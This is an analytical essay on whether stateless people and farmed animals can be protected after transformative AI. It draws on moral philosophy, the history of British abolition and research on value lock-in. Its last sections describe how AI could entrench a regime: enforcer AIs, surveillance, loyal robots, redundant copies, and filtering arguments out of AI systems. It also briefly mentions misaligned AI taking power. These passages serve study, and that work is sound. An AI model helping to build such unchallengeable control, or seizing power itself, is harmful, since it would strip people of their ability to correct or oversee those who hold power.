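# Whether neglected people and animals can be protected after advanced AI transforms society

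## Who is ignored today, and what it would mean to protect them

Every society gives some people's interests less weight than others', and almost all societies give the interests of most animals close to none. Such neglect has ended before, as when states abolished slavery and women won the vote. In both cases, people with power either came to want the change or could no longer block it. Advanced artificial intelligence could make both less likely. It may take over the work that makes ordinary people hard to ignore, and it may let whoever controls it keep present arrangements in place for a very long time. Will anyone still be willing and able to correct the neglect after that? If not, what could people do beforehand?

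Stateless people are one neglected group. A 1954 UN convention defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers its national under its own law. *Five things to know about statelessness* (2024), a briefing by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, lists the trouble they can have getting schooling or health care, marrying, voting, opening a bank account, finding a formal job, owning property or travelling. Most have never left their home country. Many are stateless because of discrimination against their minority, and some only because of how a nationality law is worded. In 24 countries, mothers cannot pass on their nationality on the same terms as fathers.

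Broilers, chickens raised for meat, are another neglected group. Their growth rate has risen more than fourfold since the mid-twentieth century, according to Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska (2026), in *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens*, and their bones and joints do not always keep up with the muscle. The fast-growing breeds are slaughtered at five or six weeks old. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, scored the gait of 51,000 birds in 176 flocks at about 40 days of age. They found that 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all, although farms had already been culling lame birds. *Slow and steady wins the race*, a later comparison of breeds, notes that researchers think birds with a bad enough gait are in pain. The survey is old and breeders have since selected for sounder legs, but the review by Lisiecka and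 colleagues still treats lameness as a current problem. It warns against blaming growth alone, because feed, housing and infection also play a part.

A stateless woman can explain what has gone wrong and, given the chance, organise with others to change it, whereas a chicken needs someone else to do both.

### Terms

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is one, though it has no duties to anybody. A moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or a society gives moral weight. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer's book *The Expanding Circle* (1981), but the image of an expanding circle is a little too simple. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that concern for some groups, such as dead ancestors, may have shrunk over time, and that no single scale of distance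 puts all beings in order. It also asks whether membership depends on attitudes or on conduct. For example, John thinks animals don't matter but is vegan because he believes cruelty to animals breeds cruelty to people. Mary thinks animals matter but eats them anyway, so John's behavior is better for them. Defining the circle by attitudes puts animals in Mary's but not John's, and defining it by conduct does the reverse.

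Speciesism means giving an interest less weight merely because of the species of the being that has it. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 on the model of "racism", so using it implies an accusation. Philosophers dispute whether the accusation is fair.

The term "transformative AI" comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of Karnofsky's more detailed tests is whether AI can do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, at roughly what it would cost to employ people. Replacing human work is the route that matters most for neglected groups, so the term here means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, by doing most work that now needs people. Such AI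 could transform the economy and still be poor at many things people do well, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at almost all mental tasks and superintelligence far exceeds them.

### Three things that protection can mean

People who want advanced AI to respect everyone's values may want to protect any of three things. The first is a being's interests, so that its life goes well. The second is the moral views that neglected people hold, so that those views help shape what the world becomes. The third is neglected people's power to make decisions about their own lives and about what they share with others. In a decent democracy, protecting one of these usually protects the others, but there are three cases where it doesn't.

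Suppose a rich monarchy contains a minority with good houses, good hospitals and no vote. Its members' interests, in the everyday sense of health and comfort, are well served. But their moral views count only where the monarch happens to share them, and if the heir dislikes them, they have no way to protect themselves. Having a say is probably also one of a person's interests, but it is harder for those in power to grant. A generous ruler, or a well-meaning AI system, can provide hospitals without giving up any control, but has to give some up to provide real votes.

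Suppose a government floods a valley that an indigenous people regard as an ancestor, and rehouses them beside a clinic and a school. The officials expect them to live longer and may be right, but they have still overridden the people's view about what the land is and what anyone owes it. A better clinic does not address that view, because it was never about the people's own comfort. The right to vote would not be enough to protect it either, because a people who make up one per cent of the electorate can vote against the dam and lose. To protect their view, the law would have to give them a more specific power, such as a veto over what happens to that valley. Conversely, a park service that shared their reverence could save the valley without asking them, which would satisfy their view but give them no say in the decision.

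A hen has an interest in being free of pain and able to walk. She holds no moral views, so the second aim doesn't apply to her, and she can decide little more than where in the barn to stand. She can have a proxy, meaning a person, institution or AI system that acts for her, but proxies make mistakes. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* describes Susan, who sincerely cares about animals but believes that any existence is better than none. She therefore supports factory farming, because the animals would otherwise never have lived. Susan's moral circle includes hens by most definitions, but they don't benefit from being in it.

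The aims can also conflict. Many people who escape poverty buy more meat, and many believe that eating it is right. A reform that gave these people more power, or gave their moral views more influence, could leave more hens in worse barns. Protecting animals can therefore only mean protecting their interests, while people are owed at least that and would have reason to complain if they got nothing more.

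### How many are neglected

Groups with less say tend to have worse statistics. Among neglected groups, people in extreme poverty have the best. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts 811 million people, one in ten, below $3.00 a day in 2026. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year and line, so the figure is accurate to within a few per cent. The number has fallen from around 2.3 billion in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, but the rate has not moved since 2019. Aid grants aimed at reducing poverty, one measure of the weight richer countries give these people, came to $19.1 billion in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division. That was 0.02% of donor countries' national income, a share that has been flat since 2015. Other aid also reaches poor people, so this understates the total.

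UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) estimates that there were 4.5 million stateless people at the end of 2025, but adds that the true number is probably much higher because many are not in any register. The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, account for 41% of the reported total. During 2025, 46,100 stateless people acquired a nationality. At that pace, and with no new cases, it would take almost a century for everyone in the reported total to acquire one.

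Slaughterhouses killed about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles UN Food and Agriculture Organization data. That is roughly eleven animals per person, most of them chickens. The total rose about 1.85% that year, while the human population grew 0.87%. It excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*.

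The FAO records fish by weight, not number. Fishcount, a fish welfare project, divides the tonnage by the estimated mean weight of each species, and estimates that an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish were caught each year between 2000 and 2019. Around half of them were made into fishmeal and oil. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* adds about 130 billion farmed fish for 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The gap between the low and high estimates for wild fish alone is about twelve times the land-animal total.

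Fishcount measures a welfare problem as severity times duration times numbers, so a headcount covers only one factor. Duration matters a good deal, because a broiler lives for six weeks while a person can be stateless for eighty years. A full comparison would also need an estimate of how much a chicken or an anchovy can suffer, which is much harder to produce than a headcount.

### Why the neglect might be wrong, and why it might not

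Singer gave the best-known argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975). It rests on equal consideration of interests, the principle that a given amount of pain counts the same whoever feels it. If a chicken's pain counts for less than a human's, some difference must explain why. The usual candidates are reason and language, but babies and some severely disabled people lack them too, and hardly anyone thinks their pain counts for less. That leaves species itself, which Singer thinks is no better a reason to discount pain than race is. The principle allows different treatment, since a person with plans for the next forty years may lose more by dying than a hen does. Singer had already applied similar reasoning to distance in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), arguing that someone who would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child from a pond has the same reason to save a starving child abroad.

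The view implies that animal suffering could completely outweigh human concerns, which some readers take as a reason to reject it. Even if each land animal's suffering counts for a thousandth as much as a person's, the suffering of the land animals slaughtered in a year matters as much as the same suffering, over the same few weeks, in 88 million people.

Rights views do not depend on adding up harms and benefits. Tom Regan, in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), argued that any being with beliefs, desires, memory and a welfare of its own has a value that nobody may trade away for the benefit of others, however many they are. It follows that farmers should stop using such animals, even if they could give them roomier barns. Regan was confident of this for mammals past infancy but less so for birds and fish, which is a problem because birds and fish make up nearly all farmed animals. Hannah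 Arendt gave the classic statement for stateless people in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She wrote of a "right to have rights" because people without a state had found that nobody would enforce the rights they supposedly held as human beings.

On relational views, what we owe others depends on our history with them. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argued in *Zoopolis* (2011) that humans brought domesticated animals into their society, made them dependent, and so owe them something like membership in it. This argument closely fits broiler chickens, whose bodies fail because of how people bred them. It also fits a minority whose families have lived for generations in a country that disowns them. On this argument, humans owe wild fish little beyond leaving them alone.

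Other philosophers argue that partiality is justified. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), Bernard Williams denied that favouring humans resembles racism. He argued that there is no standpoint outside human life from which to weigh species against each other, and that loyalty to one's own kind needs no further justification. David Miller has defended a similar loyalty among fellow nationals, arguing that they owe each other more because they share institutions and a history. Peter Carruthers went further in *The Animals Issue* (1992), arguing that morality is what rational agents would agree to among themselves, and that animals have no direct claims on anyone because they cannot make such agreements.

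Ordinary partiality excuses less of the neglect than it first appears to. A parent may feed her own child first, but she may not take a stranger's kidney for that child. Almost everyone who defends special ties accepts some limit of this kind on what people may do to outsiders, though they disagree about where it lies. Stateless people pose a further problem for national partiality. Robert Goodin argued in "What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?" (1988) that letting each state look after its own people makes sense as a way of dividing up duties owed to everybody. On that reading, everyone is responsible for a person whom the division has left out. Carruthers's position is different because it denies that animals have any claim at all, but he then needs a separate explanation of why babies have one. The charge of serious wrong is therefore stronger for people than for animals. For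 animals, it depends on rejecting Carruthers and the strongest forms of loyalty to humans, but not on accepting Singer, since most milder views also have difficulty justifying a bird's pain for the sake of slightly cheaper meat.

### The argument in steps

1. The present neglect of these people and animals is a serious wrong.
2. It will end only if someone with power is both willing and able to end it.
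3. Advanced AI may take the ability away from those who are willing, or freeze the unwillingness of those who are able.
4. So anyone who wants the neglect to end should secure protection before or during the transition to transformative AI.

The third step says only "may", so the conclusion is a precaution, and its strength depends on how likely the danger is and whether anything people set up now would last. The second step focuses on decision-makers, as does *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, because sympathy for a moral patient helps only through what influential actors do with it. In a future run by elites or AI agents, everyone else's sympathy would help only indirectly, if at all. Outcomes for people and animals could also differ. The EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) debated the motion that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. Only someone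 who accepts that motion can largely concentrate on the human half of the problem.

Premise 1 rests on the moral arguments above. Premise 2 can be tested against the history of reform before AI, and against the hope that wealth and technology will end the neglect without deliberate effort. Premise 3 depends on whether values could become fixed (value lock-in) and on how much leverage people keep, meaning their ability to make decision-makers worse off for ignoring them. It also depends partly on whose interests developers build AI systems to weigh, since those systems may come to hold power themselves. Premise 3 would be weaker if better reasoning reliably widened moral concern. The conclusion could be carried out through bargains between those who care about the neglected and those who do not, or through laws and institutions that represent those without power.

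## How neglect was corrected before AI

Excluded groups have won protection by organising and resisting, by finding allies who acted from conscience, and by persuading courts to read the law in their favour. Sometimes excluding them also became less profitable for the people who had gained from it. Most reforms had several of these causes. The abolition of slavery in the British Empire had all of them, and historians still argue about how much each contributed.

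### The end of British colonial slavery

The first step came in 1772, when English judges ruled that a slaveholder could not send an enslaved man out of the country by force. The man, James Somerset, had been put on a ship bound for Jamaica by his owner. Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian of the British Empire, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people took the ruling to mean that the common law did not recognise slavery. The ruling freed nobody in the colonies, but it sharpened the contrast between Britain, which had no slave laws, and America, where slavery was everywhere.

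The organised campaign began in 1787, when a mostly Quaker group founded a society in London to end the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, travelled the country for the society, encouraging people to form local committees. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* traces the organisers in one town, Plymouth. Its committee turned a description of the slave ship *Brookes* from parliamentary hearings into a diagram of captives packed between the decks, which became the campaign's best-known image. The leaders were respectable men, and attorneys supplied nearly a quarter of the names on an 1826 request for a public meeting, though a maidservant from a nearby village had given a few shillings in the early days. The leaders asked for modest things, such as milder treatment of the enslaved and gradual abolition.

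In July 1833 the *Monthly Repository* counted nearly 1.25 million petitioners against colonial slavery, about one for every thirteen inhabitants of Great Britain, children included. Signing required little sacrifice, however. Brown remarks that canvassing in Nottingham was easy because hardly anyone there stood to lose from abolition. The obstacle was Parliament, where slaveholders had well-placed friends and helped draft the rules meant to restrain them. The campaigners overcame its resistance twice, both times after political changes unrelated to slavery. A short-lived ministry that took office in 1806 included several opponents of the slave trade, and Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. The Reform Act of 1832 then widened the franchise and produced a House of Commons much less friendly to slaveholders.

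By then enslaved people had themselves pushed Parliament toward abolition. At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of Jamaican plantation workers, led by a Baptist deacon named Samuel Sharpe, stopped work, and two days later the sugar estates began to burn. *Revolutionary Jamaica* (Age of Revolutions, 2017) estimates that between 20,000 and 60,000 of the island's 300,000 enslaved people rebelled. According to Ward's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (2022), the rebels damaged about a tenth of the sugar estates and the authorities reportedly killed around 500 people. One missionary guessed that militiamen had murdered as many as 2,000 more. White colonists blamed missionaries for the revolt and attacked them. Some missionaries went to Britain and told parliamentary committees that delaying abolition would bring another rebellion. Scanlan, in *Slaves and Peasants in the Era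 of Emancipation*, concludes that the attacks on missionaries forced Parliament to act, and Ward thinks Parliament abolished slavery to prevent further disorder.

*Revolutionary Jamaica* goes further and treats British abolitionism as little more than useful propaganda for a freedom won in the colonies. Marques, in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, calls this kind of reading an overinterpretation. Enslaved people had been revolting since antiquity without ending slavery as an institution, and most Western countries that passed emancipation laws did so without a revolt just beforehand. This is a good argument against the claim that revolt alone was enough to end slavery, but a weaker one against the claim that the Jamaican revolt made abolition happen sooner.

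Ward's research suggests that the revolt and the petitions strengthened each other. Deaths among enslaved Jamaicans had exceeded births by a growing margin. By separating those born in Africa from those born in Jamaica, Ward found that this was mainly because the last Africans whom slavers had brought over before 1807 were ageing. The Jamaican-born population was replacing itself by the late 1820s, and more infants were surviving. These findings count against the view of some historians that the growing deficit was a sign that worsening treatment drove people to rebel. The political news, however, had changed. Campaigners in London had begun to demand immediate emancipation, and word reached Jamaica that enslaved people could now take their freedom.

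The economic explanation comes from Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which argued that Britain abandoned slavery once industrial capitalism no longer needed it. Brown says most specialists now reject the crude version of this argument. The abolition movement arose when the slave trade was at its height, and he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable. Ward's evidence on infants also counts against the explanation, since owners had reason to invest in children who would not work for years only if they expected slavery to last. Economic change probably did weaken resistance to abolition in Britain, where fewer of the rich depended on plantations by the 1820s.

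Parliament then paid slaveholders to end their remaining resistance. The compensation came to £20 million, or 40% of government spending in 1833, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) records that the Act emancipated more than 800,000 people, so slaveholders received roughly £25 for each person freed. Those people received no compensation, and adults had to keep working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

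Britain also spent heavily to suppress other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, treat this as a rare exception, because states almost never sacrifice much for moral aims abroad. At the peak, over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols freed some 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil passed its own law against it in 1850.

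Abolitionists helped to protect the interests of enslaved people but gave them very little power, including little say in the terms of their freedom. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, observes that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected them to keep working much as before. Scanlan finds that mainstream abolitionists borrowed the slaveholders' picture of a contented black peasantry under white management, a picture that apprenticeship fitted well.

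### Was abolition bound to happen?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, relying heavily on Brown's book *Moral Capital* (2006). HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies the same view. Brown distinguishes between disapproving of something and acting against it. He thinks that almost every moral tradition had seen something wrong with slavery, but that people had found ways to live with it. He compares this to the way people eat meat today while knowing that it is cruel. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements for lessons in animal advocacy, quotes a contrasting remark by the historian Robert Fogel that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years".

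Brown therefore has to explain why anyone organised, and his answer is the American Revolution. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so each side found it useful to call slavery a disgrace. After Britain lost the war, its elite briefly wondered what had gone wrong with the empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way for a person or a nation to show virtue. In the podcast, Brown called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely" from the standpoint of the eighteenth. He thought the unlikely part was mostly that a movement began at all, and that once one had lasted for decades, some law against slavery became far more probable. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says only that abolition was not inevitable, and does not call it unlikely or highly contingent.

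Brown also argues that the rest of the world followed Britain because it was the strongest power of the age, and that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. Haiti, where enslaved rebels ended slavery in the 1790s, is surely an exception. Still, if Britain's choice had that much influence, abolition elsewhere adds little evidence of a general trend.

The rival view is that industrial societies would have turned against slavery sooner or later. Mass opposition to slavery and the Industrial Revolution appeared in the same country at about the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if they were unrelated. Surveys also find that as countries grow richer and better educated, their people tend to care more about individual freedom and less about tradition. Brown calls the link from wealth to abolition wishful thinking, because Rome and the richest states of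 eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He also doubts that machines would have made slavery obsolete, because owners used slaves as servants, soldiers, officials and sexual victims as well as field hands. He gives more credit to democratisation, which gave the vote to middle-class people who resented the privileges of slaveholders.

Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* makes a different criticism of MacAskill, that he credits abolition to moral entrepreneurs and neglects the role of revolution, war and buying out slaveowners. This is fair, especially for the United States, where it took a civil war to free about four million people. But it doesn't make abolition look more inevitable, since wars and revolts can be lost.

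The dispute over whether abolition was likely may never be settled, because nobody can rerun the nineteenth century. If abolition depended on an unusual run of events, we shouldn't count on another to help today's neglected groups. If industry and democracy made it likely, those forces will help these groups in future only if they still work after AI has taken over most human labour.

### Why past progress may be a poor guide

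MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop this worry in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They grant that prevailing views on slavery, civil rights and the treatment of women have improved over the last few centuries, but argue that this doesn't give us much reason to expect the improvement to continue.

One argument for doubting moral progress is that we judge the past by values we inherited from it. Whatever values had won, the people who inherited them would probably look back and see progress. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. This is a good reason to distrust a general feeling that history is going well, but it is weaker where we have evidence from the victims themselves. People risked losing an ear or a limb to escape plantations, and anyone can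 see from this how bad slavery was for them, with or without modern liberal values.

They also suggest that liberal values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. An industrial economy needs educated workers who can move between jobs, and treating such people badly may have been costly. If AI does the work, that pressure could disappear. The Jamaican revolt also relied partly on the planters' need for workers, since it began as a strike. If machines had cut the cane, Sharpe's followers could still have burned the fields, but refusing to work would not have cost the planters anything.

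Much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty came because the victims advocated for themselves: they persuaded others, protested, went on strike and built movements. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of chickens, which can do none of these things. They conclude that even if progress continues in this way, it may not reach beings that can't advocate for themselves.

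Abolition is an awkward case for this argument because enslaved people could also act for themselves. Almost all the petitioners were free people in Britain acting on behalf of strangers, but the revolt of the enslaved frightened Parliament too, perhaps more than a million signatures did. Reforms that their beneficiaries could do little or nothing to bring about are better tests.

### Reforms won by proxies

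Children in textile mills got help in the same week of August 1833 as enslaved people in the colonies. The Factory Act barred children under nine from most mills, limited the hours of older ones and created a small inspectorate. Evangelical Tories and doctors campaigned for such limits, but so did adult mill workers, who stood to gain from them. Mills could not easily run without children, so a shorter day for children was likely to mean a shorter day for everyone. Economic change also helped, at least later on, when child labour was already declining for other reasons. In a study of American states between 1880 and 1910, the economist Carolyn Moehling found that minimum-age laws for factory work explained little of the decline.

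People with severe cognitive disabilities are a harder case, because many of them will never be able to organise. In 1971 an association of parents in Pennsylvania sued the state for excluding their children from public schools and won a settlement that opened the schools to them. Congress extended the right to disabled children across the country in 1975. The children could not have won these rights alone, and depended on parents who loved them, could vote and could hire lawyers.

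Other proxies served their clients badly. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had labelled feeble-minded. Her own lawyer had sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he barely contested the case. Historians now think she had no cognitive disability.

Animals have had proxies for two centuries. In 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to treat horses, cattle or sheep cruelly. Two years later William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the antislavery cause in Parliament, helped found what became the RSPCA. Their involvement suggests that concern for one neglected group can carry over to another. Cruelty laws have worked best against acts that people have little need for, such as beating a carthorse. Legislators have tended to make exceptions for cruelty that is part of an industry's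 ordinary methods. Many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, and the US government does not apply the 1958 federal humane slaughter law to poultry, which make up nearly all the land animals that Americans eat.

Cage bans did confront an industry. The European Union agreed in 1999 to ban barren battery cages for laying hens and gave farmers until 2012 to comply. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved a measure that requires cage-free housing for hens, including hens in other states whose eggs are sold in California. Hens played no part in either result, so the self-advocacy argument is false if it means that voiceless groups never win. But European law still allows larger, furnished cages, and neither reform addressed the fast growth that cripples chickens raised for meat. Going cage-free adds a little to the price of eggs. Replacing fast-growing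 breeds would cost more, and ending chicken farming would require people to give up a food most of them eat every week.

People who campaign on behalf of others seem to succeed when the reform costs little or when the beneficiaries have relatives among the voters. Only the first condition can help animals. Their advocates also depend on their own powers, such as voting, suing and buying from other companies. Hens have no such powers, so if ordinary people lose theirs after the transition to transformative AI, hens will lose their most effective advocates.

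Meanwhile, the treatment of farmed animals has mostly worsened. In 1948, the year the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the US Department of Agriculture and a supermarket chain held the national final of the Chicken of Tomorrow contest, in which breeders competed to produce a meatier bird. Descendants of birds like these became more common over the following decades, even as human rights spread. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, according to the Forethought essay, and it now accounts for most of the land animals slaughtered each year. The essay also describes the huge rise in imprisonment as a step backwards, so progress has been uneven even for humans.

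This growth probably reflects wealth and technology more than a loss of sympathy. More people can afford chicken, and breeders learned how to produce it cheaply. People may well care more about animals than their great-grandparents did. If so, the record is more worrying. The harm grew much faster than sympathy did, because the people who profited from the new methods didn't need the animals' consent.

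### Security and the moral circle

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, offer a general theory of when moral circles widen. They think humans evolved to adjust their morality to their surroundings. Where disease, scarcity and hostile neighbours were common, suspicion of outsiders was useful, and signs of these dangers still trigger it. In safe and prosperous surroundings this suspicion tends to stay dormant, and people can extend concern to strangers and even to animals. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, meaning it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, stress that perceived threats matter as well as real ones, so a demagogue can shrink a safe population's moral circle by convincing people they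 are in danger.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchanan and Powell see no uniform tendency towards inclusion, and they expect gains to erode if harsh conditions return. Security is also necessary for reform but not enough to produce it. In a later book, *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan suggests what else might be needed. According to *Debating Buchanan’s Our Moral Fate* (2021), he stresses that people are capable of open-ended moral reasoning and are motivated by wanting to see themselves as moral. The second factor resembles Brown's point that Britons came to treat opposition to slavery as proof of virtue.

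The history of abolition only partly fits the theory. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but war with France and fear of revolution stalled the cause for over a decade, as the theory would predict. Yet Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, while Britain was still at war with Napoleon. Factory farming is stronger evidence against the hope that security will be enough, because it developed in some of the safest and richest societies in history.

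The theory gives some grounds for hope about the age of advanced AI. If AI makes almost everyone secure and prosperous, caring about stateless people and chickens should become easier than it has ever been. But this depends on people feeling secure, and a country could grow richer while many of its citizens feared for their jobs or expected a war with a rival power. The danger is greatest during the transition, so governments and companies that make long-lasting decisions in those years may do so while moral concern is unusually narrow.

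## How values could become fixed after advanced AI

Reformers usually lose a few times before they win. British abolitionists could keep trying after their defeats because slaveholders had no way to stop Parliament from changing. Advanced AI may give some future government or company a way to prevent such political change. A group could then remain neglected even if most people changed their minds about it.

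### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in*, a Forethought paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a sharp narrowing of what could happen in the long run. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. Global value lock-in is a point before which powerful actors might come to hold many different values, and after which they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. The definition also covers a lock-in that ends after millions of years, even if civilisation continues, as long as it makes a large difference to how good the future is.

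Suppose any one of five governments might come to dominate the world, and two of them would protect chickens after another century of debate. One of the other three takes control and ensures that everyone who holds power after it is also indifferent to chickens. Farms, cities and technology may all change a great deal later, but nobody with power will ever try to protect chickens.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it raises the question of who finds the change impossible. For example, an AI system built to oppose a change may be able to make it but never will. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition also has a drawback. It doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his first idea from a society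 that has examined its values for centuries and is open to argument but unlikely to change its mind. Advocates for a neglected group would much prefer to face the society, because they could still try to persuade it.

MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but one of his main worries is rulers who could change course and keep choosing not to. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence, since uncertainty can fall by any amount. An event has persistently path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone otherwise, if its consequences last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how good we should expect the distant future to be. "Lock-in" is still a useful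 term for the strongest cases.

### A constitution that AI enforces

MacAskill describes the clearest mechanism, in which a country, company or alliance with no serious rival could keep its chosen constitution in force forever once AGI exists.

The rulers begin by training an AI system to understand the constitution, which can be subtle, and to have the goal of enforcing it. Writing preserves only part of what people meant, so nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a new technology. An AI system could spend years questioning the constitution's founders about borderline cases and keep every answer.

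The rulers then give the system the power to enforce the constitution. The system might run the country itself, or the rulers might build all police and military robots to obey the constitution, to consult the system when the text is unclear, and to stop anyone from making robots with other loyalties. Many regimes have fallen because soldiers changed sides or stood aside, which these robots would not do. Surveillance could also make a rebellion hard to plan. Samuel Sharpe could organise tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans because overseers could not watch them all. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that a rich AI economy could assign a human-level AI to watch each person using only a small fraction of its capacity, though they doubt that a regime would need to go that far.

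Copies stored in many places protect the AI system that guards the constitution from accidents. If a computer stores many copies of each piece of data and uses the version that most of them share, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. An earthquake or a fire would then leave the system intact, and only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it.

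The hardest part is keeping the system's goals the same while it learns. An AI that enforces laws in a changing world has to take in new facts, and these could change its goals. The rulers can deal with this by periodically restarting the stored original and having it check whether the newer systems still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Finnveden and colleagues suggest running several copies of the original and giving each the same evidence in a different order. If their verdicts differ, something arbitrary has influenced them. If an argument keeps causing trouble, the institution can train a weak AI to recognise it and keep it from reaching the other AIs.

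This last precaution is the most worrying for neglected groups. Suppose one of the enforcers reads Peter Singer on animal pain and concludes that the constitution wrongs chickens. The original, which has not read Singer, would see that the enforcer no longer shared the founders' values and would report a fault. Values that could not survive an honest argument might therefore last because nobody would be allowed to have that argument.

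Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal, so a plan to lock in values could fail at the start. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of this problem to be solved. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive because a dominant ruler could forbid rival AI. The system's values would only have to be close to the founders', since the alternative is to trust many generations of human heirs. If people can't solve the problem, or don't solve it in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, which would not bring back ordinary politics either.

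*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values, however sophisticated initially, will misfit the new situations that advanced AI creates. This is probably true, but a constitution can stay in force even if it fits badly. Rulers can tolerate the strange verdicts it produces, or they can prevent new situations by halting technology and growth. If they do halt them, value change seems fairly easy to avoid. The misfit is therefore a better reason to expect a locked-in society to treat some beings badly than to expect it to collapse.

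Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens. These are estimates of what is feasible, and the researchers spend much less time on whether anyone would want to make a society that stable.

Values could become fixed without a world government. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their police and military robots to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's AI closely enough to be sure it would comply.

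### Long lives, chosen heirs and safe borders

Death has always limited rulers' ability to make their values permanent. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and gave his monuments names meaning that they would stand for ever. After he died, the old religion returned and many of the monuments were torn down. AI may remove this limit by speeding up medical advances that extend life, or by imitating a ruler closely enough to succeed them. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI copy of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with duplicates.

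Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. But long life alone may matter less than this suggests. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Most dictators seem to lose power for other reasons, so an immortal dictator would also need robots to stay in power.

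Even a ruler who dies could choose what the next generation believes. Most new minds may be AI systems, whose makers select their preferences, and parents may one day be able to select their children's preferences too. A dictatorship would not need secret police if all its citizens were designed to approve of it. Democracies could also design their citizens' values, with good intentions. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better views, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If British parents in 1700 could have fixed their children's morals, they would have raised children who accepted slavery. Most parents today would probably raise children who accept keeping chickens in broiler sheds.

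People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A zealot could choose never to doubt his religion again, and friends might press each other to lock in their political views as proof of loyalty. Someone could use this well, for instance by making herself permanently unable to approve of slavery. But she might also lose the ability to notice a wrong that her community has overlooked.

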